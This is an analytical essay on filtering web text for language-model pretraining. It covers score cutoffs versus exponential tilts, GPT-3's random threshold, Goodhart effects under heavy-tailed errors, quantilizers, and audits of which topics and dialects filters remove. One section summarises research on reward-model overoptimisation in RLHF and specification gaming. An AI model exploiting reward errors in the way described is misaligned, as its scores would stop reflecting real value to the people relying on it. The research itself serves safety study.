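An exponential tilt shifts the whole bell curve right by 1/β without changing its width. Its KL divergence is 1/(2β²) and its effective share is exp(−1/β²). Matching the cutoff's KL divergence requires β = 0.466, which gives a mean score of about 2.15 but reduces the effective share to 1%. Matching the cutoff's effective share requires β = 0.659, which gives a mean score of only 1.52.

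Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, give formulas for the cutoff's mean and for the mean of a tilt with equal KL divergence, which make it easy to repeat the comparison for other kept fractions:

| Kept by the cutoff | Mean score, cutoff | Mean score, tilt of equal KL (its effective size) | Mean score, tilt of equal effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
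| 95% | 0.11 | 0.32 (90%) | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.18 (25%) | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 2.15 (1%) | 1.52 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 3.03 (0.01%) | 2.15 |

The third column is always higher than the second, as the first proof implies. The last column isn't always lower, because for filters that keep more than about 42% of the corpus, a tilt has a higher mean score than a cutoff of the same effective size. For stricter filters, the cutoff has the higher mean. A light cutoff gains little because it only removes the worst documents and gives mediocre and excellent documents the same weight.

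For a given effective size, a ramp gives the highest possible mean score, above both rules. Documents below a threshold get no weight, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) covers the underlying problem of maximising a mean when the average squared weight is limited. With normal scores and an effective size of 10%, the ramp starts at about 0.95, includes 17% of the documents and has a mean score of 1.87. It resembles the rising curve that Olmo 3's developers preferred to a step.

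### What the numbers imply for training

With the tilt at β = 0.466 and a training run one tenth the size of the pool, the number of copies of each document in the run is a tenth of its weight.

| Score | Copies under the cutoff | Average copies under the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 53 |

Half of the training text would come from the top 1.6% of documents, each expected to appear more than once. Another 19% would come from documents that the cutoff rejects. The tilt therefore gets its higher mean score by repeating a small number of documents many times, which a developer with plenty of good text has no reason to do. When text is scarce, the developer has to repeat some documents anyway, and the case for favouring the best ones is stronger.

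An effective size of 1% doesn't mean that a model would learn a tenth as much as it would from the cutoff's 10%. The formula measures noise in an average, and a language model isn't estimating one average. A fifth reading of a textbook chapter may still teach it something, and two different pages may contain the same facts. The absolute amount of text matters too, since 1% of 10 billion documents is 100 million documents. I would treat the effective size as a warning about repetition and use experiments to measure how much the repetition hurts learning.

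The mean score isn't the goal of training either. Both proofs take the score as given, so they don't show whether a document scoring 4 is more useful than one scoring 3. A tilt relies heavily on such differences at the top of the range, while a cutoff ignores them.

### Zero weight and small weight

Unlike a cutoff, a tilt gives every document in the corpus some chance of appearing in the training text. Neither can add a kind of text that the corpus lacks. In the example, the tilt gives a document with a score of −2 about one chance in 7,300, so if the corpus has a million such documents, roughly 140 will appear.

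Whether that is good depends on the kind of score. For instructions on making a pathogen, even 140 documents may be too many, and a developer who wants none of them needs a cutoff. A quality classifier is more likely to have given low scores to some good text that doesn't look like its reference set, such as poetry or transcripts of speech. A small weight keeps a little of this text in the corpus, which may not be enough to teach a model much but gives it some data on how such text continues.

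### Errors near the threshold and at the top

Raising a document's score from 1.27 to 1.29 changes its weight from 0 to 10 under the example's cutoff, but increases it by only about 4% under the tilt. Documents within 0.1 of the threshold make up 3.5% of the corpus, about a third as many as the filter keeps. If retraining the classifier moves scores up or down by 0.1, a good part of the filtered corpus could change, even though the documents that swap places have nearly the same score.

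The tilt is more sensitive than the cutoff to errors in high scores. If a classifier gives a document 3.5 when it should get 3, the tilt nearly triples its weight, from 62 to 183, while the cutoff gives it a weight of 10 at either score. A spam page that happens to get an extremely high score would therefore appear once after a cutoff and possibly dozens of times after a tilt.

A cutoff ignores how far below the threshold a score falls. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti illustrate this with losses, where changing every value on the unselected side of the threshold by an arbitrary amount leaves the conditional value-at-risk unchanged. They count this as a defect because a risk measure should differ between two investments when one is never worse than the other and often better. It is mostly harmless for filtering, since the developer discards those documents.

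### The scale of the score

A percentile cutoff depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms leaves the same documents in the top 10%. The optimality proof also applies when a document's true usefulness is any increasing function of its score, so the cutoff gives the highest mean usefulness possible without repeating documents, even if the developer doesn't know the function.

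The weights in an exponential tilt depend on how the score is expressed. Suppose a classifier gives one document a 99% probability of belonging with the reference set and another 90%. If the score is the probability and β = 1, the first document's weight is 1.09 times the second's. Many classifiers also report the log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. If the score is the log-odds and β is still 1, the first document's weight is 11 times the second's, even though the classifier, the documents and their order are the same.

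The log-odds scale has a natural meaning. For an ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of reference text and ordinary web text, the odds equal the ratio of a document's frequency in the reference set to its frequency on the web. A tilt with β = 1 multiplies the web frequency by this ratio, which produces the reference distribution. A real classifier only approximates this, and a developer may not want a corpus that closely imitates a small reference set.

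As with rewards of 1 and 0, a developer can choose a target and calculate β from it. Dymetman shows that the temperature, the mean and the KL divergence determine one another for any bounded reward that varies, although in general the developer has to find the values numerically. As β approaches zero, a tilt on a graded score puts all the probability on the documents with the highest score, which may be a single page, so lowering β doesn't reproduce the developer's cutoff.

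### Putting weights into a training run

A cutoff needs one comparison per document. A developer can apply graded weights in several ways:

- Sampling draws each training document with probability proportional to its weight, so high-scoring documents come up repeatedly.
- Repetition fixes the number of copies in advance. A document due 2.3 copies gets two, plus a third with a probability of 30%.
- Loss weights leave every document in the data and multiply its contribution to the training objective. This avoids repeats, but the model spends as much compute on a document with a weight of 0.01 as on one with a weight of 10.
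- Random acceptance goes through the corpus once and keeps each document with a probability that depends on its score.

A cutoff can also be combined with weighting. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English and French models, describes using one quality score both to filter documents and to weight them during pretraining.

Soft weighting is also a form of conditioning, in which each text is accepted at random with probability a(x). Huang and colleagues rescale a bounded reward to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as a(x). Conditioning on acceptance gives each text a probability proportional to p(x) · a(x). A hard cutoff is the special case in which a(x) is always 1 or 0. For an exponential tilt, a(x) is exp((s(x) − s_max)/β), where s_max is the highest score in the corpus.

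This can waste an enormous amount of text. If the highest score in the normal example is 5, the tilt with β = 0.466 accepts about 0.02% of documents, compared with the cutoff's 10%. An identity in Huang and colleagues' paper accounts for the loss:

−ln(accepted share) = KL(accepted ‖ corpus) + average of −ln a(x) over accepted documents

In this case, the total in nats is 8.4 = 2.3 + 6.1. The 2.3 is the change in the distribution, which is the same as for the cutoff. The 6.1 comes from coin tosses that discard text without changing the distribution any further. A cutoff involves no coin tosses, so its second term is zero.

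A developer can avoid most of this waste by accepting every document above some score c and applying the exponential weight only below it. Levy and colleagues define an objective that combines a limit on each example's weight with a KL penalty, and solving it gives weights of exactly this shape. The rule becomes a hard cutoff at c when β is very small, and purely exponential weighting when c is very high.

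Random acceptance never uses a document twice, so the limit of 1/Z applies, where Z is the accepted share. By the second proof, a hard cutoff that keeps the same amount of text always has at least as high a mean score. The only reason to accept documents at random is to keep some low-scoring text.

### GPT-3's random threshold

OpenAI used a random cutoff to filter Common Crawl for its language model GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company trained a quality classifier with curated text, including Wikipedia and books, as its reference set. For each document, it drew a new random number from a Pareto distribution with α = 9 and kept the document if that number exceeded 1 minus the document's score. The aim was to take mostly high-scoring documents while still including some that looked unlike the curated text.

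The details of the random number generator matter here. A textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1, and 1 minus a score between 0 and 1 is never more than 1, so the rule would keep practically everything. But the paper's formula calls a function in NumPy, a Python library, that draws from a version shifted to start at 0. The chance that such a number exceeds y is (1 + y)^−9. With y = 1 − s(x), the acceptance probability is

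a(x) = (2 − s(x))^−9

Published results fit this version. *The Pile* (2021), the paper on an open text collection, reports that the same rule with a different classifier keeps 58.9% of Common Crawl at α = 1 and 6.0% at α = 9. The textbook version would keep 100% at both values.

Near a score of 1, the rule is almost an exponential tilt. The acceptance probability equals exp(−9 · ln(1 + y)), and ln(1 + y) is close to y when y is small, so a(x) is close to exp(−9 · (1 − s(x))). That is random acceptance for a tilt with β = 1/9. Further down, the two separate:

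| Score | Pareto rule, α = 9 | Exponential, β = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 13% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.012% |

At a score of 0, the Pareto rule is 16 times as likely to keep a document as the exponential rule. Even a small chance of keeping each low-scoring document adds up when most of the web scores badly. If 990,000 documents have scores near 0 and 10,000 have scores near 1, the Pareto rule keeps about 1,900 of the first group and nearly all of the second, so low-scoring documents make up 16% of the filtered corpus. With the exponential rule, they would make up about 1%.

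The accepted share depends on the classifier as well as on α. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) puts the share that OpenAI discarded at about 98.7%, which leaves 1.3% accepted. The Pile's classifier accepted 6.0% at the same α. *Data-Juicer* (2023), which presents a data-processing toolkit, reports that a rebuilt version of the GPT-3 classifier accepted shares roughly in line with OpenAI's.

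OpenAI set α to 9 to match the distribution of its classifier's scores on WebText, its own collection of better web pages. The Pile's developers set α to 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed, and this gave even a document with a score of 0 a one-in-eight chance of getting in. Neither group chose α by solving one of the optimisation problems above.

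## Why selecting on an imperfect score can fail: the theory

A cutoff selects for anything that raises the score, including the scorer's mistakes. To separate the two, write a document's score as

U = V + X

where V is the document's true value to the developer and X is the error. A dull page with a V of 0 and an error of +3 gets the same score as an excellent page with a V of 3 and no error, so a cutoff can't tell them apart. The developer cares about the average V among documents with U ≥ t, and how it changes as t rises. If the average score keeps rising under stricter selection while the average V stalls or falls, that is a Goodhart effect.

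### Normally distributed errors

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, both with a mean of zero. Let c be the share of the score's variance that comes from V:

c = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The combination V − cU is then uncorrelated with U. For jointly normal quantities this also makes it independent of U, so its average is zero at every score, and documents with a score of u have an average V of cu. Averaging over the documents that pass gives

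mean V given U ≥ t = c · (mean U given U ≥ t)

If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, c is one half:

| Kept | Mean score U | Mean V | Mean V with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Half of the apparent gain is error at any cutoff, but a stricter cutoff still gives better documents. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) describes selection in this case as "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

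A less noisy score is always at least as good if the kept fraction stays the same. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove this for any joint distribution of value and error, when the noise grows or shrinks by a constant factor. With an absolute cutoff, a noisier score can produce a higher mean value because it keeps fewer documents. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is −1.645. An error-free score keeps 95% of documents, with a mean V of 0.11. Adding an error with the same spread as V reduces the kept fraction to 88% and raises the mean to 0.16. An error-free score that kept 88% would give a mean of 0.23. Lu and Smits show that with independent normal errors, noise can raise the mean at a fixed cutoff only if the error-free filter keeps more than about 80%. A developer comparing two classifiers should therefore compare them at the same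 kept fraction, not the same threshold.

### Errors with a heavy tail

An error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, 51% of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 51% of those above 400 are also above 500.

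Thomas and Kwa showed that a heavy tail can remove the whole benefit of strict selection. As t rises, the average V of the selected items returns to the average for the whole population. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, their technical appendix, proves this under the following conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For two independent draws of X, the chance that their sum exceeds a very high value is about twice the chance that a single draw does. A huge total therefore almost always comes from one huge draw. Lognormal and Pareto distributions have this property.
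- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some power p above 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t rises.

Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and the threshold is 100. A document with a V of 0 needs an error of at least 100 to pass, which has a one-in-a-million chance. A document with a V of 2 needs an error of at least 98, which is only 6% more likely. The cutoff therefore barely favours the better document, and almost no documents are good enough to pass with only a small error. If the error were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold were 5, the document with a V of 2 would be about 4,700 times as likely to pass as the one with a V of 0.

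The appendix also proves a converse. If V has no upper limit and the tail of the error X is light enough that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, the average V of the selected items rises without limit as the cutoff rises. Normal errors meet the tail condition, and so do errors with a fixed maximum.

Independent error can make a filter discard useful text, but it can't make the kept documents worse on average than the corpus. Among documents with the same error x, the cutoff keeps those with V ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest values can't reduce an average. Because the error is independent of V, each of these groups has the same average V as the corpus before filtering, so the average V of all kept documents can't be lower than that.

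These results are about limits, but a simulation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives some idea of when the decline begins. It drew N items and selected the one with the highest score, which is about as strict as keeping the top 1/N. The value V had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal errors, the selected item's V rose steadily with N. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, V rose at first and began to fall when N was around 100 or 1,000. Keeping 10% of a corpus is much less strict than that, although V could peak at a looser cutoff if the score were noisier than in the simulation.

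### Conditioning and KL penalties

Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to earn high scores from a second model, the reward model. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward has a heavy tail, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

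The proof works by moving a small amount of probability far into the tail of the error distribution. Suppose again that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ in the original distribution. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 increases the average error by about 150 but produces a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats, less than that of a filter that discards 1% of a corpus. If V is independent of the error, its average stays the same. A small KL divergence and an excellent average score are therefore compatible with no improvement in V. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of V, and V is unbounded, relaxing the penalty raises the average V without limit.

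Kwa and colleagues consider a KL penalty the more realistic description of reinforcement learning, and they include conditioning on U ≥ t to show that the problem isn't peculiar to KL divergence. Conditioning is the better description of a corpus filter, because it is exactly what the filter does. A KL penalty can also allow a much larger increase in the frequency of a single bad item. In the example above, the extreme outputs become 10¹⁴ times more frequent, whereas a cutoff that keeps a tenth of the corpus can't make anything more than 10 times more frequent.

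### How well the theory fits text filters

Many quality classifiers give a probability between 0 and 1, so their errors can't have a heavy tail in the technical sense. Kwa and colleagues face the same problem with language models, which have a finite number of possible inputs. They treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

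A percentile cutoff depends only on the order of the documents, so the score's range offers little protection against scoring errors. The danger depends on how many of the highest-ranked documents are there by mistake, which can't be determined from the distribution of scores alone. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that its classifiers' scores concentrate near zero, with a flatter tail at higher scores. That tail could consist of excellent pages, badly misjudged ones, or both.

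Thresholds are also finite, which can make the theorems too reassuring. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the score is perfect for 99% of pages. The other 1% come from a spam template that happens to add 10 points, whatever the page is worth. The error has a maximum, so the theory promises an unlimited V as t goes to infinity. At moderate thresholds, this happens instead:

| Threshold | Kept | Spam share of kept pages | Mean V |
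|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 2% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 6% | 1.43 |
| 1.75 | 5.0% | 20% | 1.72 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 31% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 88% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Mean V peaks when the filter keeps about 5% of pages, then falls almost to the corpus average as the threshold rises. It recovers only at very high thresholds. At a threshold of 14, only the best of the template pages pass, and their mean V is 4.2, but the filter keeps about three pages in ten million. No developer would filter that strictly, so the limit the theorem describes has no practical importance here.

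Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate such a breaking point in advance, and they call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI to avoid an irreversible loss of control. Developers of a filter are in an easier position because they can train small models at several thresholds to estimate where performance peaks, and a bad choice wastes only a training run. Training experiments have found that performance can decline under strict filtering.

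The right definition of value, V, is also unclear. Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifier-based filtering improved models' performance on downstream tasks but did not necessarily make them better at predicting the text of the high-quality reference set. Whether a cutoff succeeds can therefore depend on how V is defined.

The independence assumption fits worst. A classifier trained to recognise encyclopedia articles underrates good poems and will probably overrate empty pages written in an encyclopedic tone. Such errors affect whole genres and matter even at lenient thresholds. Suppose poems and articles have the same normal distribution of V, but the classifier marks every poem down by one standard deviation. A threshold that keeps 10% of the articles then keeps only 1.1% of the poems, and rejects many poems that are better than some of the articles it keeps.

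Errors that depend on the true value V can defeat strict selection even if they average zero at every V and have light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the score is exact for documents with V above 1 or below −1, but has normal errors with a variance of 4 for the mediocre documents in between. At high thresholds, nearly all the kept documents are mediocre ones with large positive errors. The paper gives the limit of their average V as 0, but it should be 1, because the better mediocre documents need smaller errors to pass. Either way, the average stops improving. It would rise without limit if every document had the larger error, so making the score more accurate for the best documents makes strict selection worse.

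Filtering can even leave text that is worse on average than the full corpus. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case where very bad items have huge errors in their scores, half of them upwards and half downwards. The cutoff rejects the items with downward errors, but enough of those with upward errors pass to outweigh the good items.

When readers questioned the independence assumption, Thomas and Kwa agreed that it is strong and probably false in practice, but defended it as reasonable for a toy model. To a reader who found "catastrophic" too strong a word for an outcome no worse than not selecting at all, they explained that they had assumed independence because they wanted to study a single mechanism, the selection of random error. Others had already formalised how optimising one goal can damage another. Thomas and Kwa considered that kind of failure more important overall,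 but found it more interesting to show that selection can fail even when error and value are independent. Their defence of the theorem is fair, but its guarantees, such as never doing worse than random, don't carry over to a classifier that misjudges particular genres.

In the paper's tests, scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. If those errors were independent of value, stronger optimisation should have kept helping, but earlier experiments with small reward models had found that it eventually did harm. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and value explains the discrepancy.

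### Kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection to a goal. The paper's basic model uses a threshold on the measure, so it applies directly to filtering.

Regressional Goodhart means selecting for noise along with value. It happens with any inexact score, even without correlated errors or a change of domain. The normal example and Thomas and Kwa's heavy-tailed example are both cases of it, but the noise only reduces the benefit of selection in the first and eliminates it in the second.

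Extremal Goodhart occurs when the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds at extreme scores. The scorer may have learned too simple a rule, or the documents with those scores may be of a different kind. For example, longer explanations might be better on most of the web, while the longest pages are machine-generated lists. The error then depends on the type of document, and stricter selection shifts the corpus towards the type the scorer misjudges. A fixed cutoff on an existing corpus is enough to cause this.

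Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. A developer who rewrites pages until they score well may add phrases that raise the score but add no information. Filtering alone can't have this effect because it doesn't change the text of the pages it keeps.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. If website owners learn which style passes a popular filter, they can write advertising in that style, which will create a correlation between high scores and unwanted content. Pages written before a filter existed can't have targeted it, but spam written to deceive search engines may also deceive a quality classifier.

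### A limit on how common unwanted text can become

One guarantee holds for every kind of error. The limit on how much a topic's share can grow also applies to any other kind of document, B, including one that nobody has thought to look for:

share of B after filtering ≤ p(B) / Z

Here p(B) is B's share of the unfiltered corpus. The limit doesn't require light tails or independence.

Jessica Taylor used this bound to design AI agents that would be less likely to exploit mistakes in their goals. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes her proposal, the quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as those a person might take, by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top 10%, say, instead of always taking the highest. The same rule applied to documents is a percentile cutoff. The expected harm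 from using the top 10% is at most 10 times that of the original distribution, and from the top 1% at most 100 times.

The protection weakens quickly as the filter gets stricter:

| Kept fraction Z | Largest possible increase | Limit for a kind that starts at 1% | Limit for a kind that starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 times | 1.05% | 0.0105% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10 times | 10% | 0.1% |
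| 5% | 20 times | 20% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 times | 100% | 1% |

If a filter keeps 1% of documents, the bound allows a kind of document that started at 1% of the corpus to fill the whole filtered corpus. The spam template comes close to this limit because practically all of its pages pass at thresholds up to 4. When filters are applied one after another, their limits multiply. If one keeps 10% and the next keeps 20% of what is left, the share of one kind of document can grow up to 50-fold.

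*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee as a lower bound on performance. Suppose a score never understates a document's value V, and overstates it by k on average across the unfiltered corpus. If the filter keeps a fraction Z of the corpus, the mean V of the kept documents is at least their mean score minus k/Z. With normally distributed scores, tightening a filter from 10% to 5% raises the mean score by 0.31 standard deviations, but k/Z grows from 10k to 20k. The lower bound therefore rises only if k is below about 0.03 standard deviations. With a larger k, the actual value might still improve, but the bound does not guarantee it.

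Carey also ran experiments that resemble data filtering. He ranked recordings of people playing simple games by a flawed score and trained models to imitate only the top fraction. In Hopper, the flawed score rewarded leaning forward, while the true score rewarded distance and staying upright. Imitating the top 1% of recordings worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but milder cutoffs made little difference. In a driving game and a pinball game, the models trained on filtered recordings did somewhat worse than the model trained on all of them. In all three games, the models trained on filtered recordings did better than agents trained directly to maximise the flawed score. The pinball dataset had only 380 recordings, so the strict cutoffs may have left too little to learn from.

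Carey's floor disappears if the score can also understate value by any amount. He proves that only the unfiltered distribution has a guarantee in that case. The 1/Z bound doesn't help either, because it limits only how much a kind of document's share of the corpus can grow, so a cutoff can still remove every good poem if the classifier gives them all low scores.

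## Which subjects and speakers filters remove

To find out whether a filter discards every poem, an auditor can sort documents by subject or author and compare how many in each group pass. Sorting is difficult because web pages rarely come with a subject label and almost never with facts about the author.

### The early record, 2021 to 2024

The first audits examined filters from around 2020. Open corpora such as FineWeb-Edu now use different quality classifiers, so the audits' numbers are mostly out of date. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still cites two of these audits when discussing whom quality filters exclude.

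In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus of 365 million English web pages. One of C4's filters deletes any document that contains a word from a public list of obscene terms, originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this filter and found that it had removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

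To identify speakers, they used a statistical model of English dialects that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data about race. The word list removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of everything else. African American English made up just 0.07% of documents after the filter, which implies that it was already rare before it, at about 0.11%. These estimates may be less reliable because the model was built for tweets.

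Dodge and colleagues also grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while others concerned medicine, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In the sample of removed documents they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

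Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They used each school's postcode to link its articles to census data. Articles from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher.

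Subject affected scores much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Under GPT-3's random threshold, a 35-point difference, from 0.40 to 0.75, makes an article about nine times as likely to pass, whereas a one-point difference changes the chance by only 5% to 9%.

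The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as those from reliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did. Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) learned about authors more directly, from the "about" pages that many websites have. They collected 10.3 million sites with such pages and used the pages to identify each site's subject, its location and, for individuals, their occupations. Then they ran ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on another page from each site.

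In a simulation where each filter that gives a numerical score kept only its top 10% of pages, a classifier whose reference set consisted of pages popular on Reddit kept 32% of pages from news and media sites and 43% of pages by game developers. One trained on Wikipedia kept 26% of pages from research and university sites. When the filters instead removed only the bottom 10%, the Reddit-based classifier removed 31% of pages by home inspectors. In a regression that included location and type of author, many topics had stronger effects on quality scores than the other variables.

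All the filters generally kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, though the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. For example, a set of simple rules from the language model Gopher removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Location mattered most for the English detectors. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and in others the detectors misclassified English text full of foreign names as another language.

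### Topics and formats in newer classifiers

Lucy and colleagues let an algorithm sort pages into topics. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, found that automatic clusters mostly follow a page's subject and miss what kind of text it is, so they wrote two lists of categories by hand, 24 topics and 24 formats. A journal article and a forum thread about vaccines both have the topic "health", but only the article has the format "academic writing". A large language model, Llama 3.1, labelled 80,000 pages for the main training stage of a much smaller classifier. The classifier then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens. On pages where Llama was confident, the classifier agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

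The corpus came from Common Crawl and had already passed through rule-based cleaning and removal of duplicates. Wettig and colleagues scored it with the classifiers from FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM and kept the best 30 billion tokens by each score, or about 15%. A filter that ignored subject and format would pass 15% of every category. Dividing each category's share after filtering by its share before, and multiplying by 15%, gives the actual pass rates:

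| Category | Share of corpus | Pass rate, FineWeb-Edu | Pass rate, DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 58% | 31% |
| History | 2.3% | 59% | 21% |
| Health | 6.5% | 33% | 18% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 16% | 24% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 3% | 16% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 3% | 8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 3% | 23% |
| Adult | 1.1% | about 0% | 18% |
| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6% | 63% | 29% |
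| Creative writing (format) | 1.9% | 10% | 43% |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3% | 8% | 22% |
| Product pages (format) | 11.5% | 5% | 4% |

Both classifiers are meant to measure quality, but their results in this table have little in common except high pass rates for science and low ones for product pages. The differences fit the way developers trained them. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts ratings of educational value for schoolchildren, and pages about video games rarely have much. The reference set for DataComp-LM's classifier includes popular Reddit posts, which may explain the classifier's high pass rates for comments and stories. That classifier also passes adult pages at slightly more than the average rate, so it can't also serve as a safety filter.

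Since a quality filter changes the mix of subjects so much, some of its benefit could come from the new mix and not from picking better pages within each subject. Wettig and colleagues tested this by copying the mix without the selection. They gave each combination of topic and format the share it had after filtering, but filled that share with randomly chosen pages. Then they trained models with about 1 billion parameters on each version and averaged their scores on nine tests:

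| Training data | FineWeb-Edu | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| The filter's mix, random pages | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| The filter itself | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Share of the gain from the mix | 84% | 35% |

Most of what FineWeb-Edu's classifier achieved on these tests could therefore have come from training on more science and history and less entertainment. DataComp-LM's classifier seems to rely more on choosing the right pages within a category. Splitting the KL divergence into a part between topics and a part within them also suggests this. When a filter keeps 15% of a corpus, the result has a KL divergence of 1.90 nats from the original. Based on the published topic shares, the change between topics accounts for about 0.39 nats with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.11 with DataComp-LM's.

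Using FineWeb-Edu's mix raised test scores with a comparatively small change to the corpus. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. On held-out pages from the unfiltered corpus, it was 12.1 for the model trained without a filter, 12.9 with FineWeb-Edu's mix and 14.7 with the full filter. The full filter also chooses pages within categories, which added 0.4 points on the tests but moved the model much further from ordinary web text.

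### Filters for harmful text

Quality filters say nothing explicit about groups of people, but toxicity filters respond to words that often appear near mentions of them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 documents each from a 2024 crawl. Software found people's names in the text and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, for their gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in the results covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each figure is the percentage of mentions that a filter removed:

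| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
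| Quality, Reddit links as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

(Dolma is an open corpus, and profanity-check is a free program that developers of The Pile used.)

Harm filters generally remove mentions of women more than mentions of men, sometimes by a factor of three or four, but women's share of all mentions barely changes because the filters remove so little. Women account for 21.5% of mentions in the unfiltered samples, 21.2% after C4's word list, and 24.7% after the quality classifier based on Reddit links. A developer who used both filters would end up with a higher share of mentions of women than in the raw crawl.

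These rates would be higher for a filter that works on whole documents. *What Are They Filtering Out?* applied the word list to single sentences, whereas C4's filter deletes the entire page if it contains a listed word. The method also finds only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, and it misses anyone the text refers to as "she" or "a Nigerian nurse".

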